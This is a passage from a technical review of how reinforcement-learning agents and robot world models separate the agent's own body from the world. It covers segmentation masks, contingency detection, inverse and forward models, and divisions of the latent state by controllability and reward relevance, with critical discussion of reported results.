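Researchers have also added masks to much larger models that learn from video. In *SelfWAM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a robot's next actions and the video that would follow. In one in ten of the video-prediction examples, the model predicted a video of the robot's future masks instead of ordinary images. This makes it a forward model of the body, because it predicts where the arm will appear after an action without having to predict colours or lighting.

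SelfWAM succeeded in 92.6 per cent of attempts on a benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, compared with 91.8 per cent for FastWAM, the model it extends. The difference is small and can't be attributed to the masks alone, because SelfWAM's video predictor also receives the robot's action and FastWAM's doesn't. SelfWAM has no separate z_self, so its gain isn't evidence that dividing the latent helps.

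In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict future masks of the robot and the objects instead of future images. A policy that uses the model's learned features succeeded in 98.3 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and in 67.5 per cent on four tasks with a real arm. They report that it clearly outperformed models that predict ordinary video. As in Segmentation Dreamer, the robot and the objects are grouped together, so the advantage comes from discarding appearance rather than from separating the robot from the objects.

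The robot's appearance seems to matter little in such tasks. *Shadow* (2025) reports that painting over the robot with its own mask, which removes its colours but keeps its outline, left success rates about the same in simulation and on real robots.

### Obtaining the mask

All of these methods need to be given masks. A simulator can provide them without manual labelling, and Gmelin and colleagues, like Pore and colleagues, ran all their learning experiments in simulation. For a real robot, an engineer can train a segmentation model. Gmelin and colleagues did so with about 100 labelled images of a Franka arm, and ALAN used 200. This takes little labelling because the robot looks the same from task to task, but a new robot may need new labels.

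Newer segmentation models reduce this work. *SegDAC* (2025) finds the robot from a text prompt such as "robot", and does so fast enough to run while the agent learns. *Learning Robust Representations for Visual Reinforcement Learning via Task-Relevant Mask Sampling* (Dave et al., 2025) uses a large segmentation model until a small network has learned to replace it, which takes at most the first 10 to 25 per cent of training.

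The mask can also be computed from the robot's joint sensor readings. *Augmentron* (2026) puts a 3D model of the robot in the measured pose and projects it into the camera's view, which requires the camera's exact position and optical properties. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) treats this method and segmentation as complementary, because segmentation needs no camera calibration and works on video of an unknown robot.

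Segmentation and projection also produce different masks when an object, such as a cup, blocks part of the arm from view. Segmentation marks only the visible parts of the arm, so the mask has a hole where the cup is. A plain projection marks the whole arm, so its mask contains no information about the cup. This makes the projected mask the better target for training z_self, though the encoder would have to infer the hidden part of the arm.

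### Shadows and tools

Even an exact mask of the agent's body leaves out other parts of the image that change when the body moves. For example, the arm's shadow crosses the table whenever the arm moves, but it lies outside the mask. ALAN has to blur its images to avoid counting shadows and reflections as changes in the kitchen.

Tools cause a bigger problem, since the mask leaves out a hammer even while the arm is swinging it. A designer could add the hammer to the mask, but then it would count as part of the self even when it was lying on the table. Adding it only during a grasp would require detecting when the hammer starts to move with the arm. The mask doesn't contain this information, but the agent could learn it by comparing its commands with what moves.

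## Finding the self in what actions predict

An agent without a mask can still look for its body by moving and checking what moves as expected. Psychologists study a similar ability in infants called contingency awareness, the recognition that some events depend on one's own behaviour. *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy* (Watson, 1966) begins with an imagined creature that can receive rewards but can't do anything to obtain them. It would survive in a favourable environment, but it would never learn behaviour that produces rewards.

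That argument concerned rewards. Bahrick and Watson (1985) later linked it to the self in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, which suggested that people can distinguish themselves from everything else by whether what they perceive follows their movements perfectly. They sat five-month-old infants in front of two screens, one showing the infant's own legs live and the other a recording of another infant's legs. The infants spent 65 per cent of their looking time on the other infant's legs. The figure was 66 per cent when a tray and a bib hid their own legs from direct view, so they could tell the screens apart by comparing the picture with the feeling of moving. Three-month-olds showed no significant preference.

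A crib mobile tied to the infant's leg by a ribbon is a harder case for this rule. A stronger kick makes the mobile swing more, but the mobile doesn't copy the leg's path, so by the rule it isn't part of the self, even though the infant controls it. Infants often learn to work such mobiles at home, but Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, note that this learning seems less robust in the laboratory.

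### Pixels that depend on the action

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, gave contingency a definition that a program can check. Let o^a(x, y) be the colour of the pixel at (x, y) in the next image if the agent takes action a. The contingent region is

C = {(x, y) : o^a(x, y) ≠ o^b(x, y) for some actions a and b}.

In the game Freeway, pressing "up" or "down" changes the pixels around the chicken but not the cars' pixels. This definition compares every action with every other, whereas Wilkins and Stathis later compared each action with doing nothing.

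The region can include things other than a body, and its parts can be disconnected. A bullet belongs to it at the moment of firing, because the bullet appears only if the agent presses the button. Once in flight, the bullet no longer belongs to the region unless the agent can steer it, because it otherwise moves the same way whatever the agent does next.

An Atari simulator can return to a saved moment, so Bellemare and colleagues could try different actions from the same situation and label the pixels exactly. They used these labels to train a classifier that finds the region without resets, using the colours around each point. A tracking filter then turned the region into an estimate of the character's position on a 10 by 10 grid.

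Bellemare and colleagues gave the position to agents whose linear value function added up one weight for each feature of the screen. A linear function can't express that a car is dangerous only when the chicken is next to it. They solved this by making a separate copy of every feature for each of the 100 positions, which turned 28,672 features into 2,867,200. On 46 games that they hadn't used in the design, agents with the larger set scored significantly better on 17 and worse on 7. With a different starting set of features, adding the position improved scores on 22 games and lowered them on 6. A neural network can combine positions without such copies, so these gains don't carry over directly to modern agents.

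The tracker used the largest contingent region to locate the character. This fails in side-scrolling and first-person games, where each action shifts much of the screen. A robot's movements similarly shift much of the view from a camera on its wrist. In the game Asterix, the agent's actions also affected the icons for its remaining lives, which pulled the position estimate away from the character.

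The exact labels require a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A second version avoided these resets by learning how likely each pixel was to change colour after each action, and marking a pixel if these likelihoods differed enough between actions. No single threshold worked for every game. The best threshold was 0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider, and the compromise of 4 made the tracking worse in many games.

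### Locating the character with an inverse model

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for both resets and a threshold. Their attentive dynamics model is an inverse model that compares two successive images. It divides the image into a 9 by 9 grid, and each cell produces its own score for every possible action. The model also gives each cell an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its final answer is

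p(a | x, x') = softmax(Σ αᵢ eᵢ),

where x and x' are the images, eᵢ holds cell i's scores, αᵢ is its weight, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose the agent pressed "up" and the only alternative was "down". The cell with the chicken gives "up" a score of 4 and "down" a score of 0, while a cell with a car gives both 0. With all the attention on the chicken, the model assigns "up" a probability of 0.98. The probability falls to 0.88 if the attention is split equally between the two cells, and to 0.5 if it is all on the car. Training rewards higher probabilities for the action the agent took, so the attention moves to the chicken without anyone labelling the chicken.

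Sometimes the action can't be inferred from any cell. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms with few rewards, pressing a button during a jump does nothing. Choi and colleagues therefore added a term that spreads the attention out in such cases. They also trained each cell's prediction of the action separately, so that it could improve before the attention had focused on that cell. In the four games they measured, the estimated position was typically one or two grid cells from the true one. The error rose when the agent entered a new room and then fell again.

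They used the position to encourage exploration. The agent received a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. A situation consisted of the character's position, the room and the score so far. The table shows the best average scores over three runs of 100 million steps, where A2C is the standard algorithm without a bonus:

| Game | A2C | Bonus for new images | Bonus using learned position | Bonus using position from game memory |
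|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Venture | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

With a stronger learning algorithm (PPO) and 500 million steps, the bonus raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 29 to 11,618. That was a record in 2018 for an agent without human demonstrations or access to the game's memory. The gain can't be credited to position alone, because the bonus also counted rooms and scores, and the comparison with new images removed all three at once.

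An inverse model also doesn't need to find the entire body. If the elbow's motion reveals the command, the model can ignore the gripper. Multi-step inverse models, which compare images further apart, are meant to capture everything the agent can control. Choi and colleagues located the character, but they used its position only for the bonus and didn't divide the agent's latent.

### Predicting the arm and copying the scene

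A forward model has to account for more of the body, because it must predict where the gripper ends up as well as the elbow. Ego-Foresight, the method of Nunes and colleagues, uses one to divide the latent:

1. The encoder turns a few recent images into 2,048 numbers. The first part, h_s, has 2,016 of them and covers the look of the whole scene. The other 32 form h_a, the counterpart of z_self.
2. A small network takes h_a and the next planned action and predicts the next h_a. It repeats this for up to 10 steps, without seeing any new images.
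3. The model copies h_s unchanged from the start.
4. A decoder combines the old h_s with the predicted h_a and tries to reproduce the real image at the later step.

With f for the small network, D for the decoder and x_k for the real image k steps later, the training loss is

‖D(h_s, ĥ_a) − x_k‖²,

where ĥ_a is the result of applying f k times, once for each action. Nunes and colleagues add this to the loss of an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, so the same encoder learns from rewards and from prediction.

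Suppose the arm moves right while the cup stays still. The copied h_s already contains the cup, so predicting the cup again would gain nothing. It also contains the arm, but at its old position, and only h_a can give the decoder the new one. The copying therefore pushes information about change into h_a, and the action makes the arm's change easy to predict.

The copying alone wouldn't keep the curtain out of h_a, because a large h_a could record how the curtain was moving and extrapolate that motion along with the arm's. But h_a has only 32 numbers, so training should favour encoding whatever reduces the image error most. This is usually the arm, since it is large and its movement follows the commands.

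This is a preference, not a guarantee. Like the Reflective-Ethical Engine's comparator, Ego-Foresight depends on whether a change is predictable, not on what causes it, so h_a could also track the blinking lamp. An engineer could check this after training by running f with different actions from the same start and comparing the decoded images. The arm's movement should differ between runs, while the lamp should blink at the same time in every run.

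The agent also has to move in enough different ways. Once it seeks reward, it repeats much the same movements. If the arm always heads for the cup, the model can predict its path from that pattern and learn little about what each command does. Nunes and colleagues therefore begin with 25,000 steps of random commands at full strength in either direction, a stage they call motor babbling after the aimless movements of infants. *Baby Sophia* (2025) does the same with a simulated infant, which learns what its hands look like from 10,000 random steps, without labels or a preset skin colour.

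The prediction loss stays on after the babbling ends, so the model can include the hammer in the self once the agent has learned to pick it up.

### What Ego-Foresight gained

Nunes and colleagues tested the method on 26 simulated tasks, 16 with a robot arm and 10 with other bodies, mostly with five training runs for each task and algorithm. Adding Ego-Foresight to DrQ-v2, the algorithm that SEAR also extends, improved learning on 21 tasks and made none worse. Adding it to TD-MPC2, a method that plans with a learned world model, improved learning on 8 of 10 tasks and left the other two about the same. With TD-MPC2, Ego-Foresight used 32 of 512 numbers and only 1,250 steps of babbling.

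To compare speed and final performance together, the researchers measured every algorithm at the point in training when the best one on that task reached 95 per cent of the top score. They repeated this at 90 and 85 per cent and averaged the results. On this measure, DrQ-v2 with Ego-Foresight beat SEAR overall, even though SEAR had exact robot masks from the simulator. It was also competitive with DreamerV3. SEAR and DreamerV3 each did better on some individual tasks.

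The result against SEAR shows that a method can match the benefit of a mask without using one. It doesn't establish that a learned boundary is better than a mask, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Ego-Foresight predicts future images, while the decoders that Gmelin and colleagues use for SEAR reproduce the current image, and Ego-Foresight's babbling gives it different early experience.

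The extra networks add computing time. DrQ-v2 ran 155 steps a second alone and 110 with Ego-Foresight, compared with 88 for SEAR and 41 for DreamerV3. For a real robot, needing fewer steps usually matters more than computing each one quickly.

Nunes and colleagues varied the design on a door-opening task. Making h_a larger hurt performance. They suggest that a wide h_a starts to predict other things in the scene, but the total size is fixed, so a wider h_a also leaves less room for h_s. Babbling helped, though too much of it delayed learning. In some tasks the reward rose sharply as soon as babbling stopped, so 25,000 steps of babbling may be more than those tasks need. Predicting further ahead made no consistent difference.

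The width test comes closest to measuring whether the division itself helps, because as h_a gets wider, it approaches a single latent that the model predicts as a whole. But the test covers only one task, so its evidence is weak. A better test would use all 26 tasks and remove only the split, keeping the babbling and the image prediction.

Ego-Foresight probably handles moving backgrounds poorly because, like SEAR, it has to reconstruct the whole image. Since h_s holds the background as it was at the start, h_a might use some of its 32 numbers to predict the background's motion. Nunes and colleagues name pixel reconstruction as a limitation for this reason and suggest comparing latents instead.

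### Matching a felt pose to a visible body

A robot arm working alone can treat almost anything that moves predictably as itself, but a humanoid beside another humanoid has to work out which of two bodies of the same shape is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) solve this by using joint readings instead of planned actions in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. Their approach resembles the earlier example of infants and videos of their legs.

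The robot has 29 joints and watches itself through a fixed outside camera. At each moment it receives its joint readings and an outline of each body in view, without being told which one is its own. One encoder processes the readings and another processes the outlines. If the robot has its left arm raised, one of the bodies in the present image must too, but an image from another moment probably contains no such body. Training therefore raises the match between the encoders' outputs for the readings and the present image, and lowers the match with images from other times.

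An attention step lets the best-matching body dominate an image's score, much as the chicken's cell comes to dominate the inverse model of Choi and colleagues. The robot identified itself in 99.69 per cent of real test images with a person and in 99.50 per cent of simulated ones with an identical robot. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attention with a plain average, accuracy fell to 75.09 and 95.78 per cent, respectively. The test with the identical robot matters more, because the model can't pass it by learning what robots look like.

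A self-model trained on the chosen outlines then learned to predict which points in space the body fills for given joint angles. Its overlap with the true body was 0.902, where 1 is perfect, the same as when it was trained on the correct outlines. Deliberate errors in the choice of outlines reduced the overlap. With 90 per cent of the outlines correct, it was 0.867, and traces of the other body appeared in the prediction. With half of them correct, it was 0.107. The robot used the self-model to touch a lamp on a table in 44 of 50 attempts.

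This method chooses among whole bodies that another program has already outlined, so it doesn't have to find where a body ends. It would also have trouble telling the robot from a second one that instantly copied its every pose, since the joint readings would fit both.

Even finding the robot's outline can be difficult. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested an earlier self-modelling method that separates the robot from the background by colour. Against colourful leaves, the overlap between the method's outline and the true one was only 0.16. Using motion and a segmentation model raised the overlap to 0.71.

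### Is the held hammer part of the self?

For controlling the arm, including a held hammer in the self seems right, because the position of the hammer's head matters more than the wrist's when planning to hit a nail. *DIJE* (2025), a paper on how robots recognise themselves, notes that methods trained on a simulation of the robot can't recognise tools attached to it later. In tests by Nunes and colleagues, their algorithm's lead over others was larger on tasks that required tools. They attribute this to the tool becoming part of the agent's features, though the tool tasks may also have differed in other ways.

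The hammer also counts as self under Bahrick and Watson's rule, since a firm grip makes it follow the hand almost perfectly. The cup resembles the mobile on its ribbon because it responds to the arm only sometimes and with some slack. Ego-Foresight has no fixed standard for how reliably an object must respond to count as self. That depends on the size of h_a and what else must fit in its 32 numbers, so a wider h_a might encode the cup as well.

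The predicted images don't prove that h_a encodes the hammer, because the decoder also receives h_s, which shows the hammer in the gripper before the movement starts. The decoder could take the arm's new position from h_a and draw the hammer there. It can infer contact in the same way, because if the arm is now where the cup was, the cup must have moved. On real videos of an arm pushing objects, Ego-Foresight often blurred the objects that the arm would have moved, which fits this explanation. One could test whether h_a encodes the hammer by training a small readout to predict from h_a alone whether the gripper is holding it.

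Nunes and colleagues did measure which parts of the predicted image respond most to h_a, and compared them with the true robot mask in the hammer task:

| Training steps | Share of marked area that was robot | Share of robot that was marked |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 30,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 500,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

They call these figures only indicative, because they depend on the size of the image patches and the cut-off for marking a patch. If the mask left out the hammer, that could explain why a smaller share of the marked area was robot at the end, but it doesn't so easily explain why a smaller share of the robot was marked.

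The method can also leave out parts of the body. The arm's bolted base never moves, so h_s can supply it without h_a. If the elbow motor failed, the forearm would stop responding to commands and might be left out too. A body mask would still include both. For a robot that must avoid damage to itself, the mask is the better boundary here, even though it excludes the hammer.

An engineer who wants to replace the arm would also prefer to keep the hammer separate, so that the model doesn't have to relearn both.

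Putting the hammer down causes a different problem. Once the gripper opens and the arm moves away, the hammer no longer follows the commands and should be represented in z_world again. In Ego-Foresight, that can happen only when the encoder receives a new image. During a prediction, h_s still represents the scene from before the hammer was put down, so h_a has to store where the hammer lies.

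## Dividing the state by what the agent can control

Dividing the state by what the agent can control doesn't require reclassifying the hammer each time the arm picks it up or puts it down, because the arm can always pick it up again.

### Endogenous and exogenous state

Let x be the endogenous state, which actions can affect, and e the exogenous state, which they can't. A division into x and e is valid if

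p(x', e' | x, e, a) = p(x' | x, e, a) × p(e' | e).

The last factor contains neither the action nor x, so the agent can't influence e directly or by moving other objects. But e can influence x, as when wind, which is part of e, tips over the cup, which is part of x.

One trivial solution puts everything in x and leaves e empty. A useful method therefore looks for the largest e that satisfies the equation.

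For the arm at the table, e contains the wind and the curtain, while x contains the arm, the hammer and the cup. This division doesn't separate self from world, because x contains the cup as well as the arm.

The boundary also depends on what the agent can do. A cup on a high shelf is exogenous if the robot's arm is too short to reach it, but the same cup becomes endogenous if the robot is given a longer arm.

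Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use a stricter definition, in which the exogenous state never interacts with the agent:

p(x', e' | x, e, a) = p(x' | x, a) × p(e' | e).

An obstacle that blocks the arm now belongs to x even if the arm can't move it, and so does a wind that tips cups over. The curtain must then be in x too, because its next position depends on the wind, which is no longer in e. With the looser definition, the wind and the curtain can both stay in e.

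### When the agent can ignore an exogenous reward

Exogenous events can change the reward as well as the image. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent can ignore such changes. (They use the letters the other way round, with x for the exogenous part.) Suppose the reward is a sum of two terms,

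r = r_exo(e) + r_end(x, e, a).

They prove that the value of the best policy with h steps left is then also a sum,

V(x, e; h) = V_exo(e; h) + V_end(x, e; h).

The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the exogenous term is the same for every action, so it can't change which action maximises the total. Any policy that is best for the endogenous reward alone is therefore also best for the full reward.

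For example, suppose the robot earns 1 for pushing the cup to its mark, plus a bonus of 5 if the room is bright. Pushing earns 6 instead of 5 in a bright room and 1 instead of 0 in a dark one. It adds 1 to the reward in both cases, so the robot can learn from a reward that leaves out the bonus.

This result lets the agent drop the exogenous reward but not the exogenous state e, because V_end still depends on e. For example, the wind may determine which push works best. There may also be no exogenous reward to drop. If the cup earned its point only in a bright room, the whole reward would belong in r_end.

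Dropping the bonus helps because it makes the reward less noisy. The number of trials that Dietterich and colleagues need to guarantee an accurate estimate of a policy's value is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the exogenous total has a variance of 4, the endogenous total has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, dropping the first reduces the variance from 5 to 1, so a fifth of the trials will do. In general, with B for each total, dropping the exogenous reward helps only if

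Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end).

The condition fails when the two totals tend to move in opposite directions and partly cancel, because removing one then leaves a noisier signal.

To find e in data, Dietterich and colleagues search for combinations of the state variables whose next values don't depend on the action or on the remaining variables. A linear regression then estimates how much of the reward these combinations explain, and the agent learns from the rest of the reward. In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 mobile-network cells, the agent set the signal threshold at which users could switch frequency bands. Its reward depended heavily on how many people used the network. Agents that used the division finished learning in 165 steps. By then an ordinary agent had made 73 per cent of the same improvement, and it needed 90 more steps to catch up.

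Another test was designed to violate the condition, with a variance of 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. An agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward, as the theory predicts. The states in these tests were short lists of numbers, so the results don't show how to find e in camera images.

### Separating what affects the reward

Exogenous events also use up capacity in a world model that learns from images, because the model has to reproduce them. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* with Dreamer, the first of the algorithms that led to DreamerV3. They trained small, medium and large versions to make a simulated cheetah run. Model size hardly affected performance when the background was plain. Performance on the same task was much worse with a complex background, but improved with size.

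Their method, TIA, divides the latent by relevance to reward instead of controllability. One world model learns s⁺, the features that matter for reward, and another learns s⁻, the distractions. Both receive the action. The training combines several objectives:

- The two models reproduce the image together. Each decodes a full image, and a learned mask M mixes them pixel by pixel as M × (image from s⁺) + (1 − M) × (image from s⁻).
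- s⁺ has to predict the reward.
- A separate predictor tries to infer the reward from s⁻, and training changes s⁻ to make it fail.
- s⁻ also has to reproduce the whole image by itself, which stops it from ending up empty.
- Each model has to predict its own next latent.

The policy uses only s⁺. Fu and colleagues report that TIA outperformed Dreamer when videos of driving cars played in the background. It also clearly improved on DreamerV2 in three of six Atari games. A reward predictor given only s⁻ did about as well as one that always guessed the average, so little information about the reward had leaked into s⁻.

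In the tasks with video backgrounds, s⁺ contained mainly the agent's body, because the reward depended on how the body moved. But s⁺ is not a z_self, because it can include parts of the world that affect the reward. When the agent had to push a block to a goal, s⁺ contained the block and the goal, and a driving agent's s⁺ would have to include traffic lights.

TIA also depends on careful weighting. If s⁻ reproduces too much of the image, it takes over information that the policy needs, especially early in training when rewards are rare. If it reproduces too little, TIA reduces to Dreamer. Fu and colleagues had to choose the weights separately for different simulated control tasks.

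### Combining controllability with reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, classify information by both controllability and relevance to reward. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) In their example, a person wants to let sunlight into a room. Unlike the windblown curtain behind the robot's table, this curtain is under the agent's control:

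| | Affects the sunlight indoors | Doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain | a bird that the opening curtain scares away |
| Uncontrollable | the weather | a distant plane |

Opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather, and the weather doesn't affect how the curtain moves, so the person can plan by considering only the curtain. But Wang and colleagues warn that a sailor can't ignore the wind and a driver can't ignore traffic lights, even though they can't control them.

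The version they used in their main experiments has a latent x that receives actions and a latent y that doesn't:

p(x' | x, a) × p(y' | y), with r = r_x(x) + r_y(y).

The reward is a sum, as in Dietterich and colleagues' result, but here y can't affect x either, so the policy can discard y completely instead of only ignoring y's reward.

Many divisions fit these equations, including one with everything in x. Wang and colleagues therefore charge more for information in x than in y:

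L = L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y), with β at most 1.

L_recon is the error in reproducing the images and rewards. KL_x and KL_y measure how much information the new image adds to each latent beyond what its forward model predicted, and α sets their overall weight.

Suppose encoding a movement of the windblown curtain adds a penalty of 1 in either latent before weighting. With β = 0.25, the penalty is still 1 in x but only 0.25 in y, so training favours y. Encoding the arm's movement might add a penalty of 0.2 in x, where the model receives the command, and 2 in y, where it doesn't. Weighting reduces the penalty in y to 0.5, so the arm stays in x. With β = 0.05, however, the penalty in y would be only 0.1, and the arm might end up there. A designer therefore can't simply make β as small as possible.

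The table gives average rewards over three simulated tasks with five runs each. All three methods trained their policies by the same procedure, using predictions from the learned world model:

| Conditions | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video, with sensors that respond to its brightness | 212 | 261 | 563 |
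| Video and a shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

The benefit appears only when there is something to remove. The scores also varied widely between runs, and with a different method for training the policy, TIA scored slightly higher on the video background (318 against 310).

TIA failed in some tasks because predicting the reward doesn't guarantee that s⁺ contains the agent. In a task where an arm reaches for a randomly placed ball, Wang and colleagues found that TIA put the robot's position in the noise part and the background in the signal part. A shaking camera also caused problems, because a mask can't separate a robot from a background when both shift together.

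Their desk-robot test shows that x isn't the self. The robot could press a button to turn a television picture green, and its reward depended on how green the picture was. The denoised latent x contained the arm, the button and the greenness of the picture, while y contained the programme on the television, the camera's movement and the room lighting. The division removed irrelevant information from x but left the robot and its effects together there.

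Later work raised problems with Denoised MDP. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) compared Denoised MDP with its own method and reported that it had higher variance and only moderate performance when there were distractions. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that policy learning needs all the variables that matter for reward, including uncontrollable ones that Denoised MDP discards.

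### Planning around what the agent cannot control

A driver controls only one car but has to anticipate the others. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream* (not the group behind SelfWAM), keep the uncontrollable part for this reason. Their world model has an action-conditioned branch s and an action-free branch z:

p(s' | s, a) × p(z' | z).

A third branch represents the parts of the scene that don't change. Learned masks combine images from the three branches into one.

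Two training choices encourage the division. An inverse model is trained to infer the action from successive values of s, so s must contain some effect of the action. The decoder also reconstructs the controllable part of each image from a value of s predicted before the model receives that image, and the uncontrollable part from a value of z computed afterwards. The s branch can therefore reconstruct the arm, whose position follows from the commands, but not a new video frame that the model failed to predict.

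When the background is irrelevant, the policy uses only s. Iso-Dream outscored DreamerV2 on all four simulated tasks with video backgrounds, including walking (911 against 655) and cheetah running (659 against 475). The hopper results (746 against 260) are less reliable, because the standard deviations were over 300.

For driving, the policy also uses predictions of z. Because z doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the model can predict the other cars' movements once, before choosing the agent's actions. At each step, the policy compares s with the present and predicted values of z over a window of five steps and gives more weight to those that match s most closely. The agent can then brake for a car that hasn't yet reached the agent's path.

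In the CARLA driving simulator, performance fell when Pan and colleagues removed the inverse model and when they gave the policy the present z without the predictions. Removing the branch for unchanging parts lowered performance by about 15 per cent. These tests support modelling the other cars separately and looking ahead, although each used only three training runs.

Iso-Dream required different network structures for different tasks, and the researchers had to choose them using their knowledge of each environment. It also took longer to train per episode than DreamerV2.

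### Inferring the first of several actions

AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, finds the controllable state without rewards or reconstructed images. It uses a multi-step inverse model, which receives the encoded images o_t and o_(t+k), taken k steps apart, and infers the first action taken between them. With f for the encoder, the loss for one pair is

−log p(a_t | f(o_t), f(o_(t+k)), k).

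When the images are only one step apart, the encoder does not need to represent the cup, because the arm's two positions already reveal the command. If the arm instead moves left, nudges the cup and returns to where it started, its first and last positions are the same, but the cup's new position shows that the arm went left. Training with a multi-step model therefore favors an encoder that represents the cup.

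Representing the curtain doesn't help with the inference, but the loss doesn't penalise it. Lamb and colleagues add a bottleneck that limits the encoder to a small set of distinct outputs. In the theory, the chosen encoder is the one with the fewest outputs among those that predict the actions best, so it has no spare output for recording the curtain.

They prove that this recovers the controllable state under strict conditions:

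- There are finitely many controllable states and actions.
- An action in a given controllable state always has the same result.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other in a limited number of steps.
- The agent explores widely, and its choice of actions during data collection doesn't depend on the exogenous state.

The third condition fails if a cup can fall off the table, out of the arm's reach. The last condition fails if the agent pushes whenever the curtain moves, because the curtain then helps predict the action, so training can lead the encoder to keep information about it.

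Lamb and colleagues recovered the controllable state almost exactly for a robot arm under changing lights and backgrounds, and for an agent sharing a maze with other agents. They also tested the method in a simulator of real houses. Many of the experiments needed only a few thousand interactions.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes later counterexamples in which AC-State fails even when the controllable dynamics are deterministic. If those dynamics are periodic, so that states can recur only at fixed intervals, no finite number of steps is enough. The proposed fix is to add a forward model in the latent space. *Sensorimotor World Models* itself uses a one-step inverse model for continuous states and actions, where the AC-State guarantee doesn't apply.

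### Adding the division to a pretrained model

Most of these methods train a divided world model from the start. CausalDreamer, which Jha and colleagues introduced in October 2026, instead adds a division to a model already trained on many tasks. It starts from the MMBench2 world model, which has 350 million parameters and follows the style of Dreamer 4. This model's encoder turns each image into 64 vectors of 64 numbers. The encoder learned by reproducing images, without actions or rewards.

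CausalDreamer re-encodes these numbers into four groups of 1,024. The last column shows where the objects at the robot's table should go if the task is to push the cup:

| Intended content | Encoder receives the last action | Used to predict reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | yes | yes | arm and cup |
| Uncontrollable, relevant | no | yes | wind that may tip the cup |
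| Controllable, irrelevant | yes | no | unused hammer |
| Uncontrollable, irrelevant | no | no | curtain |

Training has two stages. In the first, the original image encoder stays fixed while four small networks learn to produce the groups. Let v be the original latent, z the four groups together, and Q a decoder that tries to recover v. The loss is

‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 × (error in predicting the reward from the two relevant groups).

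In the second stage, the four networks also stay fixed, and the pretrained forward model learns to predict z instead of v. Its architecture doesn't change, because the four groups together are the same size as the original latent. Each stage takes 30,000 training steps.

This loss encourages the relevant groups to encode information about the reward, but it does little to enforce controllability. The networks for the uncontrollable groups receive the whole original latent, including the arm, and nothing penalises them for keeping it. Copying v unchanged into the four groups would perfectly satisfy the first term of the loss. The second stage weakens the division further because its forward model gives every group access to the action, so it doesn't enforce p(e' | e), the property that defines exogenous state. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't test whether the controllable groups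 capture the effects of actions. CausalDreamer therefore divides the latent by controllability in its structure, but there is no evidence that the groups are functionally separate.

### CausalDreamer's results on 20 tasks

Jha and colleagues tested ten tasks that were in the training data and ten that were not. The familiar tasks included catching a ball in a cup, pushing a cube, hovering a lunar lander and playing Pong. Six of the others were altered versions of familiar tasks. Two had a new background, one had a banana instead of the cube, and three had a new maze layout. The last four were new environments with their own rules.

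In each task the agent planned by searching for sequences of 32 actions with high predicted reward. The score measures how far it got from random play towards an expert:

score = (agent's reward − random reward) / (expert's reward − random reward).

In a task where a robot finger turns an object, for instance, the scores were 217 for random actions, 1,000 for the expert and 402.2 for CausalDreamer, so CausalDreamer's normalized score is (402.2 − 217) / (1,000 − 217) ≈ 0.237.

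| Tasks | Undivided model | Undivided model with extra training | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered tasks | 0.246 | not reported | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | not reported | −0.055 |

The middle column is a useful control. This model received the same number of extra training steps on the same data, so extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on familiar tasks. (Its scores use only the first 10 of the 20 starting conditions.)

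But most of the gain comes from the finger task, where the score rose from 0.067 to 0.237. The averages for the other nine tasks are nearly equal, at 0.187 and 0.195. CausalDreamer did better on six of the ten tasks and worse on four, and Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests.

The altered tasks show a clearer pattern. CausalDreamer did better than the undivided model with both new backgrounds and with the banana (0.222 against 0.005), but worse in all three new mazes. A maze's walls are uncontrollable but essential for planning, so the division may help more with irrelevant changes than with relevant ones. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the division, because these tasks lack the extra-training control.

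In the new environments, neither model was meaningfully better than random actions, so dividing the latent didn't give the agent knowledge of unfamiliar rules. CausalDreamer's negative average comes mainly from a foraging game, where it scored −0.341. Random play earned about two thirds of the expert's reward in that game, so falling 10 points below random play produced a large negative score. Without that game, the averages were still low, at 0.070 for the undivided model and 0.041 for CausalDreamer.

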